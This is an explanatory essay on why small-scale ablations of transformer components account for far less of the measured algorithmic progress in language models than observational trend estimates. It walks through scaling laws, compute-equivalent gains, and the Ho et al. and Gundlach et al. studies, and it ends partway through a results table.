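# Why small-scale ablations account for so little of the measured algorithmic progress in language models

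## How algorithmic progress is measured in units of compute

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train one by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of writing. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the number of operations needed to reach a given quality of prediction. It comes from better model designs and training procedures, and most measurements of it also include the effect of better training text.

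Two estimates of algorithmic progress in language models differ by a factor of more than 200. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) fitted a trend to published models and extrapolated it to a gain of about 22,000 over roughly a decade, meaning that better methods improved performance as much as using 22,000 times more compute would have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested known innovations on small models, added estimates from the literature for those it could not test, and reached a total below 100. The gap matters to forecasters because many of them assume that a fixed amount of compute will produce a steadily better model each year, and that assumption is much weaker if most of the gain appears only in very large training runs.

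### Compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. Researchers estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a rule set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits the text into. The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the measure counts operations, it isn't affected by cheaper chips or by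 programming tricks that run the same operations faster.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, which is what a model would get if it always divided its probability equally among 20 tokens, including the correct one.

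### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly, as a power of compute, across many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fitted a formula with a floor under the loss. If developers split their compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, that formula reduces to

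L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and E, A and α are constants that researchers fit to data.

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would incur because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, so its value depends on the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates E at 1.84 for FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and at 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version, and attributes the drop to the filtering. Loss on cleaner text can therefore be lower simply because the text is easier to predict. This is why Patel and Han (2026), who deliberately varied the training text in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, scored their models on question-answering benchmarks rather than on loss.

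The remaining term, A / C^α, is the reducible loss, and α is the scaling exponent. The exponent is small, and small differences in it greatly change the compute needed for a large reduction in loss. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted no separate floor, estimated an exponent of 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, doubling compute lowers the reducible loss by about 3.4 per cent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues, who first subtracted a floor of 1.9, obtained 0.093 for a modern design, which means halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times more compute.

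On a plot where both axes are logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, the reducible loss is a straight line falling to the right with slope −α. Extending the line far beyond the measured points assumes that the slope stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, cautions that slopes can differ between experimental regimes and treats the scaling law as a local empirical fit.

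### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert improvements measured on different benchmarks into a common unit, training compute. The procedure is to train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same amount of compute, and then estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new result. The compute-equivalent gain is that estimate divided by the original amount. Both methods have to make the best use of their compute, or the ratio partly reflects bad tuning.

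Suppose an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^19. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, which is 4. A developer who uses 10^20 FLOP on the new method gets the model that the old method would have produced with 4 × 10^20 FLOP. That larger figure is the run's effective compute, which is its actual compute multiplied by the gain. If actual compute also grows tenfold, effective compute grows fortyfold.

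Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made this calculation for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Compute had grown by a factor of 300,000, and they measured a 25-fold efficiency gain on an image-recognition task over the same years, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. To interpret this figure, they asked what it would have taken to bring 2012 methods up to 2018 performance with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Nobody ran that experiment. Effective compute is always relative to a reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison, and the comparison often involves a model that nobody trained.

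Converting a reduction in loss into compute also magnifies it, because the exponents are small. If the exponent is 0.1, a new method that lowers the reducible loss by 5 per cent at every scale has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7. If the exponent is 0.05, the same reduction is a gain of about 2.8.

### Parallel lines and diverging lines

On the logarithmic plot of reducible loss against compute, each method has its own falling line. The compute-equivalent gain between two methods is the horizontal distance between their lines at a chosen reducible loss.

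If the new method shifts the line to the left without changing its slope, the distance between the two lines is the same everywhere. The gain is then scale-invariant, so a fourfold gain at 10^20 FLOP is still fourfold at 10^24 FLOP.

If the new method makes the line steeper, the distance between the lines widens as compute grows, and the gain is scale-dependent. Setting the two reducible losses equal makes the gain proportional to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), where C is the compute that the old method uses. With exponents of 0.06 for the old method and 0.08 for the new one, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute. A gain of 4 at 10^20 FLOP becomes 40 at 10^24 and shrinks to about 1.3 at 10^18. The lines cross at roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP, and below that the new method is worse, so a researcher with little compute might well discard it.

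Gundlach and colleagues therefore distinguish the compute-equivalent gain as a function, which gives a value for every level of compute, from the single multiplier that an experimenter measures at one level. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, explains that researchers could test an innovation at just one size if they knew it was scale-invariant. If it is scale-dependent, they have to test it at many sizes to learn how the gain changes, and the largest tests use the most compute.

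The most important case in this dispute is the transformer's replacement of the LSTM (long short-term memory), previously the standard language-model architecture. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. The transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies almost all current language models, uses an operation called attention, which lets each position in a text draw directly on every earlier position. It can also process all the positions of a training text in parallel, which suits modern chips. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales, as would be expected if the two architectures' scaling lines cross.

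### Trends and experiments

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in two ways. The observational method uses models that developers have already published. Researchers record each model's performance, its date, and either its training compute or its parameter and training token counts, then estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, describes two versions of this method. In the simple version, researchers pick a level of performance and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. In the more elaborate version, which Ho and colleagues used for the headline estimate, researchers fit a scaling law with an extra term for the date, and the size of that term gives the rate of progress.

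This approach is appealing because it captures whatever developers changed, including tuning habits that nobody wrote down, and draws on models that were too expensive for experimenters to retrain. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot assign the gain to particular innovations, and that compute and algorithms improved together over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate. Small samples can also give absurd estimates. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

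Developers often train a small model on far more text than would minimise its loss for the compute used, because a small model costs less to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this practice in its account of scaling laws. Published models trained this way look less efficient in the data than the methods behind them are.

In the experimental approach, researchers train the models themselves and control what differs between them. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition by training later designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and counting the operations used. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. An ablation is a narrower experiment of the same kind. The researcher removes one component from a modern model, or replaces it with its older equivalent, and compares how much compute the two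 versions need to reach the same loss.

This sort of control can show what caused a gain, but the measured size of the gain still depends on details of training. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each stage of training, often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four while barely changing final accuracy. They also calculated that if AlexNet's original training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, when it had almost all of its final accuracy, their estimate of a 44-fold efficiency gain would have been 30-fold. Training dozens of variants is also expensive, so experimenters train small models, and they can test only the innovations on their list.

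So the headline estimate and the ablation total measure different quantities. They would agree if five conditions held, each of which is open to doubt: the list of innovations is complete, the gains combine as expected, the gains do not change with scale, the quality of the training text has stayed the same, and the observational trend is unbiased.

### Why gains multiply

Suppose one innovation halves the compute needed and another cuts it to a third. A run of 6 × 10^19 FLOP falls to 3 × 10^19 with the first change and to 10^19 with both, so the combined gain is 2 × 3 = 6. When researchers "add up" the contributions of many innovations, they therefore multiply the gains, or equivalently add their logarithms. This assumes that each innovation gives the same factor whether or not the others are present, but Hernandez and Brown warned early on that real gains may combine in ways that are hard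 to predict.

The gap also looks smaller on a logarithmic scale. A 100-fold total falls short of the 22,000-fold headline gain by a factor of 220, but it would account for 46 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, because the base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 22,000 is about 4.3. In halvings of compute, the headline gain is a little over 14 and the 100-fold total is between 6 and 7, so nearly 8 are missing. At the headline rate of one halving every eight months, that is about five years of progress.

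## How the headline rate was estimated

In March 2024, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, posted the study that estimated the eight-month halving time. They published a corrected version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and some of the numbers changed.

### The sample

The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 had a perplexity score on a standard test text and the other details needed for the fit. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, because models from the same paper tend to share methods, and including more of them would make the result look more certain than it is.

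The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mainly newspaper text. Researchers had reported scores on these texts for years, so a model from 2012 can be compared with one from 2023. The sample covers more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute, but about 80 per cent of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Chinchilla, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, is well above that range.

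Researchers scored their models in different ways. Splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words can cut perplexity by about 30 per cent in an otherwise unchanged LSTM. In the fitted model, algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent a year, so this change in scoring alone could look like three years of progress. Ho and colleagues expected it to appear as a single jump around the time of the first GPT models, and they judged such inconsistencies too small to produce the whole trend. Adding a term for vocabulary size shortened their estimated halving time only from 8.4 to 8.0 months.

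### A scaling law with a date in it

The analysis starts from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, in its full form:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text.

Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar:

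N_eff = N × e^(g·t) and D_eff = D × e^(h·t)

where t is the time in years since a reference date. If g is 0.7, a model published one year later performs as though it had twice as many parameters. If h is 0.7, it performs as though it had twice as much training text.

Most versions set E to zero because the sample was too noisy to estimate it precisely. Including E gave a halving time of 8.8 months. A and B take a different value for each test text, while the exponents and the two growth rates are the same for all texts.

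This formula makes the strong assumptions that all models published on the same day have equally good algorithms, whoever made them, and that the gains from better algorithms do not depend on scale. The publication date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over the years, including the quality of the training text.

### From coefficients to a halving time

The fit measures how much each term of the loss falls per year with model size and data held fixed. Dividing that yearly fall by the term's exponent converts it into a growth rate for effective parameters or effective data.

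In the March text, the parameter term falls by about 0.4 per cent a year and its exponent is 0.068, so g is 0.004 / 0.068, or about 0.06. The data term falls by about 3.6 per cent a year and its exponent is 0.040, so h is 0.9. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, 0.96 a year. The halving time is then

T = ln 2 / (g + h) = 0.693 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years

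or a little under nine months. To measure the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random resamplings of the data. The median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The estimate is very sensitive to the exponents because they are small and in the denominator. If the data exponent were 0.060, which is within its 95 per cent interval, and nothing else changed, the halving time would be nearly 13 months. The fitted exponents are far below the values of around 0.3 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the models in the sample lie between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, where the published scaling laws have similar slopes and are hard to distinguish using the data.

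Nearly all the gain in this calculation comes from the data term, but the sample isn't enough to establish that split between data and parameters. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically significant. Resamplings that raise one coefficient tend to lower the other, so their combined effect varies less than either one alone. Anson Ho, a joint first author, later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters.

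A simpler formula that used total compute, without separating parameters from data, gave halving times of one to five months. The researchers rejected it because it would predict the same performance from a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as from one with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens.

### About 90 specifications

Ho and colleagues chose their preferred formula from about 90 candidates, which came from fitting 15 versions with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. The versions differed in which coefficients could vary between test texts and in how progress entered the formula. To compare the candidates, the researchers fitted each one to all the language models except one, predicted the loss of the model left out, and repeated this for every model.

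"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates its headline rate with a model that applies a single rate of progress to all test texts. The model that predicted best gave each text its own rate, but its average squared error was almost identical (0.0485 against 0.0486), so the paper used the simpler one. Pooling the ten best candidate models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, much wider than the chosen model's.

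Some of the candidate formulas allowed for gains that depend on scale. One let the exponents change over time in addition to the ordinary yearly gains. It predicted almost exactly as well as the preferred formula, but the ordinary gains still accounted for most of the progress in that fit. Another allowed progress only through changing exponents, and it did about as badly as formulas with no algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed very little.

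The corrected data give that conclusion less support. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues report an error of 0.044 for a formula that gives transformers and older architectures separate exponents and 0.047 for the preferred formula, each at its best regularisation strength. The formula with drifting exponents has an error of 0.046. Even the exponents-only formula has an error of 0.051 without regularisation, compared with 0.063 for the basic formula with no progress. The text still describes the preferred formula as the better predictor. These differences are small and don't establish that gains grow with scale, but they leave little reason to think that this sample rules it out.

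The corrections also shortened the preferred formula's halving time to 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The pooled figure became 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5, and now drew on all the main versions of the formula instead of the ten best candidates. "About eight months" therefore fairly describes the pooled results before and after the corrections, but not the preferred formula's corrected result.

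The estimate also depends on how training text is counted. Some developers pass through the same text many times, so D could mean the size of the collection or the total number of tokens processed. When Ho and colleagues used the total, assuming one pass wherever a paper gave no number, they obtained a median of 1.7 months and an interval wide enough to include no progress. They considered the total a poor definition because repeated passes bring diminishing returns, so they kept the size of the collection.

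### Where 22,000 comes from

The widely cited total comes from compounding a halving time over nine years. Ho and colleagues started in 2014, the publication year of the earliest model in their sample with known training compute, and ended in 2023. At one halving every 7.5 months, those 108 months contain 14.4 halvings, which gives a total of 2^14.4, or about 21,600.

The 7.5-month rate is the pooled figure from the NeurIPS version. The March text already gave 22,000, although its own pooled rate of 7.8 months yields only about 14,700 over nine years. Compounding makes the total very sensitive to such differences:

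| Halving time | Where the rate comes from | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 months | Preferred formula, NeurIPS version | about 210,000 |
| 7.5 months | Pooled estimate, NeurIPS version | about 21,600 |
| 7.8 months | Pooled estimate, March version | about 14,700 |
| 8.4 months | Preferred formula, March version | about 7,400 |
| 14.3 months | Slow end of the preferred interval, March version | about 190 |
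| 17.6 months | Slow end of the pooled interval, March version | about 70 |

The value in the last row is below the ceiling of 100 that Gundlach and colleagues put on the known innovations, so statistical uncertainty alone could explain the gap. But the central estimates are far apart, and the true rate would have to lie at the very edge of the pooled interval.

Ho and colleagues call the calculation a naive extrapolation. They did not observe a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold gain, anywhere in their data. They add that such a gain would be hard to observe, because an early researcher would have had to use an enormous amount of compute on methods whose results a later researcher then matched with very little.

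Their main reason for caution is that gains can depend on scale. A tokeniser or training setting that helps a small model may become useless in a larger one, and recent innovations may do little for small models. They give the example of the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters against training text. They calculated that, compared with the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model from 2022. The NeurIPS version lowers these factors to 1.25 and 1.6, though the larger model still benefits more.

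They therefore deny that their results show modern methods could make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one. Epoch AI's summary of the study also advises against using the fit to predict what small compute budgets can achieve. This concession matters to the dispute over ablations because the experimenters used small compute budgets.

The study also attributes most of the improvement in language models to increased scale. The researchers roughly estimate that training compute grew a million-fold over the period. Multiplied by the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, this gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. To divide up the improvement in predictions, they used Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over the different orders of adding them. Larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 per cent, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

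### The transformer's share

The basic formula can't isolate the effect of particular innovations, so Ho and colleagues added a factor for the transformer. It lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion, which they estimated at 4.6 per cent by fitting the formula to data from 103 transformers and 127 other models. Because the formula's exponents are so small, achieving the same reduction without the transformer would take a median of 7.2 times as much compute (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7). On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress.

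That figure assumes a budget of 10^25 FLOP. The estimate at 10^22 FLOP is almost the same, at 6.6, but the added factor leaves the exponents the same for transformers and older models, so the calculation can show little of any gain that grows steeply with scale. It also does not control for how much preceding text each model could use, and the transformer's advantage may be larger on long passages.

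The NeurIPS version raises the median estimate of the transformer's gain from 7.2 in the March text to 9.6, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. In both versions, Ho and colleagues also cite a separate result from Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched the performance of Seq2Seq, a 2014 design, on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues wrongly attribute a figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues, probably because of this citation.

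The researchers also tried to measure progress without transformers by fitting only the older architectures. The median halving time in the March text was 8.8 months, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the result was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to show whether steady progress would have continued without the transformer.

### Estimates since 2024

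Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure of what recent models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) replaced it with a capability score calculated from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The paper fitted models and benchmarks to a common scale, on which a model's expected result depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

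Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models were used to estimate how much capability a model gains from compute alone, because the models within each generation share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among models at the frontier, capability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly compute-equivalent gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every four to five months.

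The central estimate depends heavily on which LLaMA generation is used to calculate the slope. The second generation gives a gain of 4 a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the most compute-efficient models instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Other statistical methods gave figures from 2.7 to 20.

Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, because the final training run accounts for only part of the compute used to create them. Their main calculation, like the 2024 study's, assumes that gains are the same at every scale. They say that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but that they had too little data to test this.

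In February 2026, Anson Ho surveyed the available estimates for Epoch AI. Across the studies of pre-training, the initial stage when a model learns to predict text, the error bars ranged from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. He lists the 2024 result as a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 that reflects the updated data. His own best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and he warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

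These figures cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Anson Ho's best guess also includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason through problems before answering. The Rosetta Stone estimate mixes the two, because benchmark results reflect everything done to a model, including post-training, but there is little public information about post-training compute. The Epoch AI survey classes the Rosetta Stone estimate as mostly a measure of pre-training.

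Informal estimates are closer to the 2024 rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from prices in a separate paper. Their agreement only weakly confirms a rate for pre-training, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the other concerns prices. Anson Ho makes a more direct comparison in his Epoch AI survey. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from this he infers a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Differences in how labs work and which models they publish could still bias the observational estimates in either direction.

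The faster recent estimates make the missing progress harder to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. In the same survey, Anson Ho calls that implausible on its face because the two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain such a large gain.

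## What the tested innovations add up to

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, ran ablations on several components of the modern transformer and compared the whole design with the LSTM. They released their results in November 2025 and revised some of the figures for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

### A very small model

The baseline is a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues trained it on 128-token passages from C4, a public collection of web text. They used 20 training tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, so one run covers about 72 million tokens and takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. Training Chinchilla took nearly 400 million times as much compute.

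In a model this small, most of the parameters represent the vocabulary. The tokeniser has 50,257 entries, and each has a vector of only about 64 numbers. These vectors account for about 3.2 million of the 3.6 million parameters, which leaves about a tenth of the model for the layers that contain most of the tested components.

A component can look bad because the learning rate doesn't suit it, so the researchers trained every variant at three learning rates and tried more extreme values if the default was not the best. They then compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that the weakest variant achieved. At that loss, which is a perplexity of about 200, the models are still poor predictors of text.

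### The components one by one

A transformer layer combines attention with a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and applies an activation function between its matrix multiplications. The older activation function, GeLU, lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. SwiGLU computes two versions of the signal and uses one to scale the other. This requires extra parameters, and after accounting for them, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.17× gain.

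Attention by itself ignores word order, so developers have to supply each token's position. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each token's vector. Rotary encoding instead takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the result reflects how far apart two tokens are. Rotary encoding gave a gain of 1.44. EleutherAI, an open research group, had earlier found an improvement of 10 to 30 per cent. The researchers expect the gain to depend on passage length, and 128 tokens is very short for a method that developers adopted partly to handle long passages.

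Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a steady range. The original transformer normalised after each attention or feed-forward step, whereas newer ones normalise before it, which makes training more stable. This change produced a gain of 1.87, the largest among these components. Replacing LayerNorm, the older form of normalisation, with RMSNorm, which omits subtracting the average, gave another 1.09. RMSNorm can also shorten running time, but that benefit is largely missing from a measure that counts operations.

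Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference, with gains below 5 per cent. The researchers compared three common schedules, which all raise the learning rate at the start of training and then lower it along different curves.

The last component is the optimiser, the rule that decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every parameter. AdamW adapts the size of the adjustment for each parameter using its recent history, and needed 1.67 times less compute than SGD. The size of this gain depends heavily on how well the experimenter tunes SGD, which did very badly with batches of more than 128 passages. The researchers used batches of 64 and other settings that a recent study had recommended for SGD. Less careful settings would have made AdamW's advantage look much larger. In the November version of the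 paper, their estimate for the same comparison was 1.87.

No single component reached a factor of 2, and only two exceeded 1.5. Papers introducing an innovation tended to report larger gains than Gundlach and colleagues measured in their experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also found that these papers reported significantly larger gains than later papers that included the innovation as one of several baselines.

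### From the LSTM to the modern transformer

For the older architecture, the researchers built a one-layer LSTM with settings taken mostly from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs, and gave it the same tuning effort as the transformers. They left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Earlier LSTM developers used it because their data sets were small and the models tended to memorise them. The researchers had plenty of web text, and removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The reference algorithm is therefore stronger than an LSTM with the historical settings, which makes the measured gain smaller.

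At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than this LSTM. This compares two complete models, so it covers the new architecture and the later refinements together. It is a better estimate of the total gain than multiplying the individual gains, which gives too high a figure. But it applies only to very small models, because the gap widens with compute.

The 7.9 comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to training runs of several sizes. Reading the gain directly from individual runs gives 5.9, about a quarter less. The November version, which also used fitted curves, gave 6.28. These differences are small compared with the gap to 22,000, but they make the second digit of the result unreliable.

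### Borrowed estimates for the rest

Gundlach and colleagues did not train mixture-of-experts models, vary the training text or compare tokenisers. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to run at such small sizes, and changing the text or the tokeniser changes what the loss means, because the loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. They instead took rough factors from other studies: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for training text and 1.6 for tokenisers. Together these multiply to 9.6, so they account for more of the total than the gain measured in the experiments does.

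A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, which lets developers add parameters without adding operations per token. The factor of 2 is a judgement based on several studies that disagree. One study of image models found slightly less than 2, and another suggested considerably less. A third reported 3, but did not compare the best model of each kind at equal compute.

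*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The researchers trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. They gave the mixtures the same total number of parameters and the same training compute as the dense models, which removed a mixture's usual advantage of larger total size. The mixtures still performed better when about 20 per cent of their parameters were active for each token, though they needed more training tokens, which the researchers supplied by reusing text. Gundlach and colleagues infer from this study that a mixture approaches the performance of a dense model trained with twice the compute.

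Other evidence suggests that the gain is much larger in big models. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the advantage of mixtures grew with compute. Their largest test compared a mixture with 0.85 billion active parameters to a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, and the mixture performed slightly better using less than a seventh of the compute. Their smaller experiments started at around 10^18 FLOP. If the trend continues below that, the gain at 10^15 FLOP is smaller than any they measured. A factor of 2 may therefore understate the gain at the frontier and overstate it for models as small as those in the ablations.

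The factor of 3 for training text comes from *DataComp-LM* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). They held the model and training procedure fixed, changed only the text, and scored the results on up to 53 sets of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the study as showing that most common web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency at scales of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, roughly 60,000 to 6 million times more compute than the ablations used. The factor is therefore a rough spread between common collections. It is also based on task accuracy, whereas the 7.9 is based on loss, so the two gains can't necessarily be multiplied.

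The best collection in the study did better than a factor of 3 would suggest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on heavily filtered text scored 5 percentage points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 7B with one-seventh of the compute. The text accounts for only part of that gain. The two models are about the same size, so Llama 2 must have used about seven times as many training tokens, and each additional token improves a small model less. Gundlach and colleagues also mention a tenfold gain for this collection, but chose the lower figure.

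The evidence is weakest for the tokeniser factor of 1.6. For *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023), Ali, Fromm and colleagues built 24 tokenisers and trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model with each. The factor is based on the largest difference in training computation they found, 68 per cent, which arose when a tokeniser designed for English was used on German text. It split the German words into more pieces, so the same documents took more computation. For English text, the difference in computation between English and multilingual tokenisers was marginal. GPT-2's tokeniser, from 2019, came second in average accuracy on the English tasks.

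Ho and colleagues used English test texts, so a penalty for German is little evidence about the progress they measured. The main historical change in tokenisers was from whole words or single characters to word fragments, and Ali and colleagues compared only tokenisers that use fragments. That earlier change may have brought a substantial gain, but its size can't be estimated from their experiments. Gundlach and colleagues consider the figures for text and tokenisers highly uncertain and leave both out of their main totals.

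### A total of 75.8

Multiplying the measured gain by the three borrowed factors gives 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = 75.8.

| Contribution | Gain | Running total | Running share of the headline gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | 7.9 | 7.9 | 21 per cent |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 15.8 | 28 per cent |
| Better training text | 3 | 47.4 | 39 per cent |
| Tokenisers | 1.6 | 75.8 | 43 per cent |

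The headline 22,000-fold gain is 290 times larger than the combined small-scale gain from the tested innovations. A developer who had all these innovations, but got only the small-scale gain from each, would need 290 times more compute than the headline estimate implies.

The known innovations account for about 0.3 per cent of the headline gain as a plain fraction, but 43 per cent on a logarithmic scale, or just over 6 of its 14.4 halvings. On that scale, the experiments themselves account for only 21 per cent of the gain, and the borrowed factors account for slightly more.

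Over the nine years that Ho and colleagues used, a 75.8-fold gain means that the compute needed halves every 17 months. The pooled estimate behind the 22,000 figure has it halving every 7.5 months, more than twice as fast, though that estimate's wide interval includes 17 months.

Other choices for the borrowed factors would change the gap considerably but not close it. Leaving out tokenisers lowers the total to 47.4 and widens the shortfall to a factor of 464. Using 7 for mixture of experts and 10 for training text, both from much larger models, raises the total to about 885 and narrows the shortfall to a factor of 25. In their conference abstract, Gundlach and colleagues give only an upper limit of 100 for small-scale gains, which is a fairer summary of the evidence than a figure given to three digits.

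### An earlier set of ablations

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already tested some of the same ideas on somewhat larger models. They used nanoGPT, a public version of GPT-2's design, reduced to about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps on OpenWebText, another public collection of web pages. Full training of the standard nanoGPT model takes about 600,000 steps.

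The researchers added innovations to a baseline instead of removing them from a modern model. To calculate the gain, they divided the baseline's 50,000 steps by the number of steps the improved model needed to match the baseline's final loss. If the improved model never reached that loss, they compared how many steps each model needed to reach the improved model's lowest loss.

| Innovation | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
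|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

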